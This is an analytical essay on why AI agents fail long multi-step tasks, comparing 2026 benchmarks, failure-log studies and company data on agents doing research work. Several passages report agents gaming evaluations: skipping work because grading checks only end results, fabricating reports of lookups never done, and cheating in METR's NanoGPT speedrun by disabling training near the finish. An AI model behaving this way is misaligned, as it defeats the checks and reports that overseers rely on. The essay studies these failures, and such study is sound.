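APIs are the interfaces through which programs exchange data and commands. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), from the API software company Postman, tested 19 models on simulated APIs. In a typical subtask, a nightly data request has failed because its access token expired, and the agent must refresh the token and report the correct reading. The researchers ran each subtask alone and also built chains of up to 20 subtasks in the same simulated system.

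The models passed 93% of the single subtasks. Multiplying the single-subtask pass rates for each model and system gives a predicted pass rate of 41% for the 20-subtask chains, but the actual rate was 74%. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%. The 74% excludes two of the eleven simulated systems, because no model ever passed their 20-subtask chains. Including them lowers it to 61%.

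Wan and colleagues conclude that independent errors don't explain failure on their chains, and they offer two reasons why agents succeed more often than such errors would predict. One is that an agent that can handle the start of a chain tends to handle the rest. For example, an agent that has worked out how a system handles expired tokens can use that knowledge in later steps, whereas an agent given each subtask separately has to work it out every time.

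The other reason is that the grading checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. The typical successful run of a 20-subtask chain made just 14 calls, so agents were evidently skipping much of the work. The prediction of 41% corresponds to an average success rate of about 95.7% per subtask. At that rate, an agent would pass a chain of about seven subtasks 74% of the time. If a nominal chain of 20 contains only about seven subtasks' worth of necessary work, accumulation explains the result.

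The failures also look systematic rather than random. In 77% of failed runs on the systems that models could pass, the model put the simulated system into the correct state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. All but two of these 169 failures came from two systems.

Newer models similarly exceed the accuracy that independent steps would predict on a task without tools. In *CodeWalk* (2026), a model works out how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. The program has up to ten stages, each working on the previous stage's output. A stage that is fast alone becomes slow if it receives a much longer list, so the model has to keep track of sizes. As the program grew from one stage to ten, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 68.8% to 35.0%, and that of Kimi K3, an open model, fell from 63.8% to 38.8%. If the ten stages were independent and a model got each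 one right 68.8% of the time, its accuracy would be only about 2%.

This comparison makes the models look better than they are, because *CodeWalk* tests only the overall growth rate, and a mistake about a stage that takes little compute often won't change the answer. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 53.8% on one stage to 3.8% on two, while multiplying the one-stage score by itself predicts 29%. Almost all of its failures on longer programs were timeouts. A time or output limit that is generous for one step can therefore cause failures on combined steps that look like an integration problem.

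### Splitting a procedure into checked steps

If random slips are what stop long runs, repeating each step several times and taking the most common answer should make longer runs possible. For a model that gets 1% of steps wrong, with independent errors, the majority of three attempts is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. This raises the 50% horizon from about 69 steps to about 2,300, using three times as much computation per step.

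*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this approach to an extreme with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A separate agent handled each move, and the system chose the move by a vote among several samples. It completed the puzzle without an error. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially with each round of voting, as expected if errors are independent. A few moves took unusually many rounds, which suggests that the errors on them were correlated, and voting can't fix a step that a model gets wrong in the same way every time.

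Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting lengthened their runs only slightly. They took the vote over whole answers, each containing a long chain of additions, whereas voting after every step keeps later steps from building on an error.

The Hanoi system avoids accumulation, but it also removes integration from the agents' work. Each agent handles one move, and the surrounding software carries the puzzle's state from one move to the next. Someone must also know in advance how to divide the job into moves, and most multi-day projects don't come already divided.

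In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute an MD5 fingerprint by calling simple tools 196 times in a fixed order. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next. With the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those were correct. If errors were independent, that implies about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint. Some of these were development runs that the researchers had aborted, so the true success rate is somewhere between 20% and 62%. Pai and Xian describe the counts as preliminary.

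Pai and Xian's other findings are more useful for the dispute. They replaced the tools with more copies of the model, which voted on each piece of arithmetic. Most failed runs failed because the coordinating model passed on a wrong number, and correcting all the arithmetic didn't make them succeed. Pai and Xian conclude that carrying the state is harder than computing it. The errors weren't all random. Seven long runs jumped from round 39 of the procedure straight to round 48, and no successful run did.

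Success also depended on whether the scaffold, the software around the model, returned the model's own reasoning to it at each turn. Without that reasoning, success collapsed, even with the same model and instructions. Putting the reasoning in the model's visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. A weakness at integration can therefore come from the scaffold as much as from the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists how to divide credit between model and scaffold among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

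### A test on realistic work

None of these experiments takes a realistic project, measures every step alone and then measures the whole. The missing test needs ordinary work with checkpoints, such as the ten-step reporting tool from the start. An engineer would first build the tool and save the correct files after every step, along with a note of any decision that later steps depend on, such as the date format. Researchers would then run one agent, always with the same scaffold, in three ways:

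- **Steps alone.** The agent starts each step from the saved files and the note, and does only that step.
- **Whole task.** The agent does all ten steps in a row, and a hidden check records whether its work is correct after each one.
- **Restart.** The agent starts from the saved files and note after step five and does the remaining five steps.

Some whole-task runs will reach the end of step five with everything correct. Researchers can compare these runs with the restarted runs on the last five steps. Both groups have the same work left and a correct starting point, but the agent in a whole-task run did the earlier steps itself and has its own long record of them, while the agent in a restarted run received the results with a clean summary.

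The table shows this calculation for the three agents that each complete the reporting tool 48% of the time. For the component-difficulty agent, the eighth step is the hard one. The integration agent passes each step 98% of the time when the step is attempted on its own, and any two steps that it does itself have a 1.18% chance of clashing.

| Explanation | Steps alone, multiplied | Whole task | Last five steps, continuing | Last five steps, restarted |
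|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 48% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Component difficulty | 48% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| Integration | 82% | 48% | 60% | 80% |

If failures only accumulate, the agent restarted at step six has five chances to fail instead of ten, and its success rate is 0.93⁵, or about 70%. If the eighth step is the obstacle, restarting at step six barely helps, because the agent still has to complete step eight. In either case, it makes no difference who did the first five steps. Restarting after step eight would raise the second agent's success rate to 98%, compared with 86% for the agent whose failures only accumulate. Testing single steps would also distinguish the two agents.

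Only the integration agent does better after a restart than when it continues from its own correct work. A continuing agent can still contradict decisions it made in the first half, even though each one passed its check. The restarted agent has those decisions written down and only has to keep its own five steps consistent.

If continuing runs instead beat restarted ones, the agent has learned something in the first half that the note doesn't contain. That would be evidence for Hamilton's suggestion that agents get better as they go on, which is one reading of the API results. The success rate on the whole task could then exceed the product of the success rates on the single steps. This could also happen if the agent goes back and repairs its mistakes.

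Variations on the restart could narrow down the cause. Leaving out the note would show how much of the benefit comes from having the decisions written down. Replacing the note with the complete record of a correct run would show whether a long record does harm even without mistakes, as it did for the smaller models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

The test would need about 100 runs in each group to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from an 80% one. Getting 100 runs that are correct at the midpoint would take about 125 whole-task runs. The single steps would need more runs, because the prediction for the whole task multiplies their success rates, which magnifies small errors. If the true success rate per step were 96% instead of 98%, the predicted rate for the whole task would be 66% instead of 82%. With 100 runs of each of the ten steps, the prediction would have a standard error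 of about four percentage points.

One project also wouldn't show whether the result holds for other kinds of work. Researchers couldn't simply pool runs from many projects, because the runs that reach the midpoint would come mostly from the easier projects, making continuing look safer than it is. Comparing the two groups within each project avoids this.

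## Where realistic long runs go wrong

Researchers can measure integration in controlled experiments because they build the long tasks from steps they can also test alone. Most real projects don't divide so neatly, so researchers who study realistic work read the logs of failed runs and try to identify where and why each one went wrong. The 2026 studies of this kind agree fairly well on when errors happen, but much less on what kind of errors they are.

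### Errors that enter early and surface late

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, from November 2026, examined 95 failed runs from two public collections. Most of them, 88, came from Who&When, in which teams of AI agents tried to answer questions that required looking things up and using tools. The researchers left out seven logs longer than 200,000 characters, so the longest runs are missing. Claude, Anthropic's model, read all 95 logs in full and recorded the earliest error that led to the final failure, and the step at which the failure became visible.

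In the Who&When runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven.

This delay makes failed runs long. In the study's main example, the agent that renamed an account and messaged the wrong person spent the last 81 of its 98 actions reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

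*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the run became unrecoverable at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16. In 82% of the failed runs, the agent kept working after it could no longer succeed.

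Early errors seem to count against integration, which predicts that the hazard rate rises as the agent has more to keep consistent. Agents failed about 66% of the runs in this dataset, and the median decisive error came at step 7. If the hazard rate had been constant over 27 steps, the median would have been about step 10. If it had grown in proportion to the steps taken, the median would have been about step 16.

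However, the 27 steps include those the agent wasted after its error. A constant hazard rate would put the median error at step 7 if the typical task needed only 19 steps, and the rising rate would do the same if it needed only 12. Researchers therefore can't use the timing of errors to distinguish accumulation from integration unless they also know how many steps each task requires.

### What the decisive errors were

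Zhao and colleagues also sorted the decisive errors by cause. The last column of the table matches their categories to the three explanations, which the study doesn't use.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked the knowledge, or chose a sound approach and carried it out badly | 32.8% | Component difficulty |
| Misread an output, or acted before a basic check | 8.1% | Component difficulty |
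| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement, or carried on against the evidence | 19.0% | Integration |
| Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% | Either |
| Outside obstacle, or other | 9.4% | Neither |

By this count, component difficulty accounts for at least 41% of the failures, and integration for between 19% and 50%, depending on how one classifies the unverified assumptions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse information they have than because they lack ability. This doesn't necessarily point to integration, because an agent can misuse information within a single step. In one of their examples, an agent had to create a shared folder and saw a message that "sudo", a program for running commands as an administrator, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder in the wrong place. The agent made this mistake one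 step after seeing the message, so it hardly had to carry information across steps.

The table has no row for accumulation because the log of a single run shows what error the agent made but not how often it would make the same error in other attempts. An agent that forgets a requirement in one attempt out of 50 and an agent that forgets it every time can leave identical logs of a failed run.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses different categories. It attributes 42% of the failures it analyzes to wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% to fabrication, such as reporting a lookup that the agent never did. Its "integration" category covers only observations that an agent misread or dropped, and accounts for 11% of the failures. Some of the wrong decisions could be integration failures in the wider sense, since an agent can have adequate information in its record and still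 fail to use it twenty steps later.

These shares also depend on the model. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. Repeating an action that didn't work accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and 2 of o1's. Giving up or submitting an answer too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's. Because o1 had solved the easier tasks, its failures came from harder ones, so the change reflects the difference in tasks as well as in models. Zhao and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the mix may be different for the models of late 2026.

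### Mistakes come in clusters

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and biological data analysis. For the first two areas, they had correct-or-incorrect labels for every step. The table shows how often a step was wrong, depending on whether the previous step was correct.

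| Kind of work | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The steps clearly don't fail independently. Self-conditioning, in which a model's mistakes lead it to make more, would produce this pattern. So would a hard stretch in the middle of a task, or an agent spending ten steps on an approach that can't work, if annotators mark all ten as wrong.

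Clustering doesn't by itself refute Ord's constant-hazard model, in which the first mistake causes the task to fail and later ones make no difference. But the first mistake often didn't cause failure. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. The chance of success therefore depends on how often an agent makes mistakes and how often it repairs them. An agent that became better at repairing mistakes could have a longer time horizon even if it still made as many per step.

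After a first mistake, agents went on to solve 72% of software-engineering tasks but only 19% of command-line tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in feedback. In software engineering, agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test could still reveal it. Command-line tasks offer less feedback of this kind, though they may also have been harder.

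Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs, because the failure built up gradually. This pattern doesn't fit a single hard step or a single fatal mistake. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, identified a decisive error in every failed run, so their labelling scheme may make failures look more sudden than they are.

### Computer work that takes people hours

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) directly compares how long tasks take people with how difficult they are for agents. Its 108 computer tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim by reading a policy guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and revising the claim when a new email arrives. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

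The researchers called a task hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available credit on average.

| Human time | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57% |
| Over 2 hours | 76% |

All three explanations predict a rise with length. The 44% for short tasks favours component difficulty, because tasks with few steps and little to remember should be easy under the other two explanations. In one booking task, a pop-up moves before the agent can click on it, which a person would handle without thinking. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that its results don't match METR's finding that success depends mainly on human time. The evidence for this is thin, because the published percentages are consistent with only nine tasks in the shortest group, and the 44% would then be four tasks.

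Agents also took more steps on tasks that take people longer. The share of cases with 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% for the shortest group of tasks to 42.9% for the longest. This supports the accumulation view's premise that human time roughly tracks the number of steps. But agents fail more often on harder tasks and tend to keep going when they are failing, so failure probably causes some of the extra steps.

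Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the partial credit overall. If it earned full credit on the tasks it completed, it earned only about 43% on the rest. An agent that did nearly everything right and slipped once would usually have scored much higher, so rare, independent slips don't explain most of these failures. They could instead come from one wrong belief that spoils many later checkpoints, or from tasks that are hard throughout.

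The researchers' reading of the logs favours integration as the explanation. They found that agents were mostly competent at individual actions but dropped stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work and lost details they had gathered earlier. In an audit of three models, agents did worst when they had to work out unstated information, track many items or reconcile conflicting sources. In the original OSWorld, by contrast, inaccurate clicks caused most of the failures examined. Agents may now click accurately enough that other weaknesses decide the outcome. But *OSWORLD 2.0* gives examples of its types of failure without counting failures by cause, so it can't show how much of the fall in success each type explains.

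### Messiness as a rival to length

Longer tasks may also be harder because they are more like real work. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled in "messier" environments, so they rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no factors. Among the questions were whether:

- the environment changes while the agent works
- an early mistake can permanently lower the score
- the agent has to seek out information
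- the task gives the agent no way to check its answer
- the situation is novel

A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply to it. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Among HCAST tasks, each additional messiness point lowered success by roughly 8 percentage points compared with what a task's length would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after accounting for length. Each doubling of human time also lowers average success by seven or eight percentage points, so one more messiness point lowers it about as much as doubling the task's length.

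Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and the collection has very few short, messy ones. Some of the drop in success with length on METR's curve may therefore be due to messiness. It is unclear how much, because the analysis doesn't estimate how length affects success among equally messy tasks. It does estimate how messiness affects success among tasks of the same length, but Kwa and colleagues say this estimate is probably too high, because they chose factors that seemed to give current models trouble.

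Messiness doesn't seem to slow progress. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the collection. A changing environment gives the agent more state to keep up to date, which is an integration problem, and a novel situation can make a single step harder, so messiness isn't a fourth explanation of why agents fail. The messiness ratings describe the tasks that agents fail, but not how they fail.

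In one small experiment, a change that made a task take longer for people also made it easier for an AI. Kwa and colleagues started with a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of research papers. They then scrambled the file names and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file said "ARA report", and guessed. The new version removed this step.

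### One failure, two labels

All these counts depend on classifying the errors in logs, and the classifications aren't very reliable. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the same mistakes. The models' agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for ten broad families of error but only 0.30 for the detailed categories. The human experts who labelled runs for Wang and colleagues reached 0.61. Zhao and colleagues report 0.78 to 0.94, but both annotators began from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably raised the agreement.

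AI models also have trouble finding the error. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, none of six leading models located the first mistake in more than a third of the runs. That is a reason for caution about *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which used an AI model for all its labelling and reports no check by human annotators. In 40 of 88 runs, the step the model chose as the origin matched the decisive step that human annotators had marked. The two needn't match, since an early false belief can lead to a decisive mistake much later.

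Annotators can agree on what happened in a run and still disagree about how to label it. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to build a website inside a repository, the folder where a project's code and history are stored. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder and found out at step 23, when it tried to save its work. An annotator could label this a hard step, because the agent didn't check whether the command had worked, or lost state, because the agent was wrong about its location for 21 steps.

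Researchers could settle the question by replaying the earliest wrong step many times. They would restore the files as they were just before that step and let the agent continue, sometimes with its original record and sometimes with a short, accurate summary of everything known at that point.

| Failures with the original record | Failures with the summary | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Most attempts | Most attempts | Component difficulty |
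| Few attempts | Few attempts | Random slip (accumulation) |
| Most attempts | Few attempts | Integration |

In the website example, the agent had almost no record before step 2, so a summary would change little. The agent's belief was wrong from the start and it carried that belief unchanged from step to step, so this wasn't a failure of integration. The step is hard for the agent if it usually skips the check, but this was a slip if it rarely does.

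In a purchasing task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, a new message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading a request, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted vendors. Some agents kept using outdated information. Giving the agent a summary that lists all the messages in order would help show why. If it then applies the right rules, its difficulty is integrating information that arrives during the task. If it still follows the old rules, reconciling conflicting messages is itself the hard step.

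The summary must list the facts without pointing out the one that matters. If it told the agent that the old budget no longer applied, almost every failure would look like an integration failure. The rule also requires an environment that researchers can restore exactly, which is easy for a folder of files but harder for outside services. It can't classify runs that have no turning point, because they have no single step to replay. For those runs, researchers would have to compare success on the whole task with success on its parts.

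## Results on AI research tasks

Most tests of long tasks use tasks that researchers chose because they could score them. Forecasts of automated AI research depend on how well agents do different work, such as training models, writing the software that runs them and deciding which experiments to try. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published success rates for agents on their own staff's work, and outside researchers tested agents on open-ended research problems.

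### Jobs that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026 and updated them on November 18. They cover jobs that its research staff gave to coding agents during ordinary work. For the September report, an AI agent classified the outcome of each job, and OpenAI grouped the jobs by how long it estimated a person would have taken. It left out jobs whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish. Unlike METR, OpenAI didn't use a fixed set of tasks or repeat attempts, so its figures can't be used to separate random slips from jobs that agents always fail.

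OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' unassisted success rate rose from 23% to 46% on jobs of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on jobs of four to eight hours.

An agent with a constant hazard rate would have done worse on the longer jobs. They take about twice as long as the shorter ones, so under a constant hazard rate the success rate is squared, falling from 46% at about three hours to 0.46², or 21%, at about six. The table also gives the prediction from a Weibull curve whose hazard rate declines with length, using k = 0.6, the value that Ord found typical.

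| Month | 2 to 4 hours, observed | 4 to 8 hours, constant hazard rate | 4 to 8 hours, k = 0.6 | 4 to 8 hours, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 31% | 35% |

If the risk of failure per hour were constant, success rates would fall more steeply with job length than they did in either month. If that risk rose in proportion to job length, as it might for an agent with an integration problem, the success rate on the longer jobs in October would be only about 4%.

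As with METR's data, a mixture of easy and hard jobs could produce the gentler fall. Suppose agents have a constant hazard rate on every job, but complete 83% of the easier half of the three-hour jobs and 9% of the harder half. They would average 46% at three hours and 35% at six, which matches the October figures.

Improvement over time looks much the same for shorter and longer jobs. The hazard rate summed over a whole job fell by nearly half between March and October for both. Ord saw the same pattern in METR's data. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers changing what they ask agents to do. Researchers might learn to avoid jobs that agents fail, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they might hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which would understate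 it.

In the six months before the September report, more than half of the four- to eight-hour jobs that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition while failing most six-hour jobs it attempts alone.

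A record of what the researchers did when they intervened would be useful evidence. Reminding an agent of a decision it had lost track of would suggest an integration problem, fixing a function it couldn't write would suggest that one step was too hard, and telling it to drop an unpromising approach would suggest poor judgement. A count of interventions doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Kind of work against length

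Success varied far more between kinds of work than between these two lengths. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
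| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The odds of success put the effects of task length and kind of work on the same scale. In October, going from about three hours to about six divided the odds by roughly 1.6. If each further doubling had the same effect, a job would have to become about 40 times longer for success to fall from 79% to 25%. This comparison overstates the effect of the kind of work, because it uses the best and worst of the examples. The gaps between broader categories are smaller. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. By the same calculation, a job would have to become about five times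 longer for success to fall from 69% to 43%.

The type of job may also be correlated with its length. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of monitoring jobs and 25% of coding jobs, however long either takes. If monitoring makes up 38% of the jobs that take two to four hours but only 18% of those that take four to eight, overall success will fall from 46% to 35%, even though length itself has no effect.

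Job length seems unlikely to explain the whole gap in success rates between monitoring and inference jobs. If it did, the October rates would imply that a typical monitoring job takes a person about 18 minutes and a typical inference job about 12 hours. Monitoring jobs may well be shorter on average, but a fortyfold difference seems too large. Breaking down success by both kind of job and length would show how much each contributes.

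Human time is also an odd way to measure monitoring tasks. Someone who watches a training run all afternoon may only need to look at a few charts and notice when one goes wrong, whereas six hours of programming involve many more decisions. If monitoring tasks are long but have few steps, the accumulation view would predict a high success rate for them.

The low rate for inference code is harder to interpret. It could reflect component difficulty, because such code requires specialist knowledge of hardware and OpenAI's own systems. It could equally reflect integration, because a change to that code has to work with a lot of code that other people wrote, whereas an agent that monitors a run usually changes nothing that later work depends on. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers also complain that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.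 This resembles the failed runs in which an early error surfaced much later, but a hidden mistake could also come from just one badly done step.

### The gap between company data and METR's chart

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) that such data show METR's chart to be badly misleading about real work. He derives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's figures, and about 9 minutes from a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours.

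In his main comparison, Naam estimates benchmark horizons for newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. About five points on that index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. His estimates are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's. Naam objects that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks, while work inside a company is messy. He doesn't dispute that METR measures its own tasks correctly.

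Three differences between the measurements could account for part of the gap.

The first difference is whose time is counted. OpenAI's figures rest on estimates of how long a person would take, and those estimates will be shorter if the person is one of its own researchers. If the gap is as wide as the one METR found between its own maintainers and outside contractors, a job that takes an insider 16 minutes could take a skilled newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Naam allows for a gap of up to tenfold from this difference, which would still leave the benchmark estimates about three times too high for OpenAI and four times too high for Google.

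Some requests are also vague or impossible. METR checks that its tasks work, but nobody checks a researcher's message to an agent. Suppose one request in ten is bound to fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. To reach 80% overall, the agent must then succeed on 89% of the others. On the curve that fits OpenAI's October rates, this cuts the 80% horizon by almost two thirds and the 50% horizon by less than a third. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for bad requests and broken tools, and he finds that the uncertainty in this correction has little effect on his overall conclusions.

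The grading also differs. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge the outcome, and it will sometimes be wrong. Its errors matter most at high success rates. If it marked 10% of successes as failures, an agent that completed 85% of its short jobs would seem to complete only 76%.

Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between real requests and METR's tasks. The evidence is also limited to two companies. Naam says he uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published figures in comparable detail.

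Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts and extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. Drawing METR's kind of logistic curve through the two success rates for each month gives these horizons:

| Horizon | March | October |
|---|---|---|
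| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is nearly as fast as the growth in the original METR chart, although TH2's reported doubling time is shorter. The 80% horizon barely changed. Its estimate is much less certain because it lies far below two hours, where the data begin, and rounding in the published percentages alone could put the October value anywhere between 12 and 21 minutes.

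Naam can therefore be right about the 80% horizon even though agents improved quickly on longer jobs. Between March and October, their success rate on four- to eight-hour jobs nearly tripled, but they apparently remained unreliable on some jobs that take a person 15 minutes. Hard steps, vague requests and grading errors explain failures on such short jobs better than accumulation or integration does.

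### Work that nobody can check quickly

OpenAI's success rates cover the jobs that its researchers chose to delegate, which rarely include the most important decisions. Using Epoch AI's list of AI research activities, OpenAI found in September that high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' output. The rates are therefore poor evidence of how well agents would choose a research direction.

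OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas in its recent models had come from. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with all the key ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said a person had come up with the main idea, but it started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

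Even so, in another survey, 27 out of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Researchers complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. These are all opinions from inside the company, and people may overrate their own part in an idea that emerged from a conversation.

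METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. Kinniment and colleagues' title is about capabilities relevant to AI research improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, while Newsroom America's headline is about models lagging on judgement. In one test, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff. On that reading, models have improved a good deal at designing evaluations but still don't produce any that METR would use.

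The designer of an evaluation has to think of something worth measuring, turn it into tasks, and check that a model can't pass by a trick. A useless design could come from a dull idea, a badly built task, or a failure to carry a good idea from the plan into the tasks. METR could separate these causes by having models build a researcher's idea and researchers build a model's idea. If the models succeed and the researchers fail, the models' weakness is in coming up with ideas.

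METR's other judgement test, scoring philosophical arguments, is easier to interpret. A model can give its score in one step, so its shortfall against people reflects the difficulty of that step rather than the length of a chain. However, such arguments have no answer key. If METR scores models by their agreement with human raters, which seems likely, a model can also lose points by disagreeing with them for good reasons.

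METR (2026) used a similar test in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. One of the five tasks was a set of conceptual arguments with human ratings. METR had ten business days of access, which shows how little time an outside evaluator may have for work that is slow to score.

Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before has the same limit, since it covers only "well-specified tasks", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

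### The price of an improvement

Some research problems have no obvious way to solve them, but a program can check the results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

METR used the speedrun to compare agents with people by cost, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. Both make more progress with a bigger budget, which goes to labour for people and to AI and computing for agents. METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget below which an agent gets a bigger improvement than a person and above which the person does.

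METR interviewed two leading contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain, partly because it conflicts with METR's estimate of about $250,000 for the total human effort. Getting from 45 minutes to the current record takes about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each. Early gains were probably much cheaper than recent ones, but agents started from an already highly optimized record, so the relevant cost for them is that of the next 1%.

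Each agent could spend up to $10,000 per run. For that money, a person would get about a 4% improvement at METR's price. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR checked the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found that they were random noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300.

The agents' ideas were sound but rarely original. The maintainer of the speedrun thought about 70% of them could in principle go into the project, but he described most as adjusting settings. He admired one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5. Agents also cheated several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, which improved the score but would be useless in practice.

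Lost state is an unlikely explanation for these results. The agents had a working program, a timer to score every change, and improvements they could mostly make one at a time. They seem to have mainly lacked good ideas. The human contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so the effort required of both humans and agents may depend largely on knowing which ideas to try and when to stop.

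METR could test this by giving a fresh agent the first agent's improved program, a short list of what the first agent had tried, and the same budget it had left. If the first agent was short of ideas, the fresh agent should do no better.

These results are already dated, because METR tested no model newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and several stronger ones have appeared since then. It also tested agents alone, whereas researchers usually steer them. A person who chose the ideas and left the coding to an agent might do better than either working alone, although METR has sometimes found in earlier work that people did worse with AI help than without it.

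### Finished engineering, rejected research

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to a whole research project in two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did the engineering, but the researchers whose papers supplied the research questions rejected both results.

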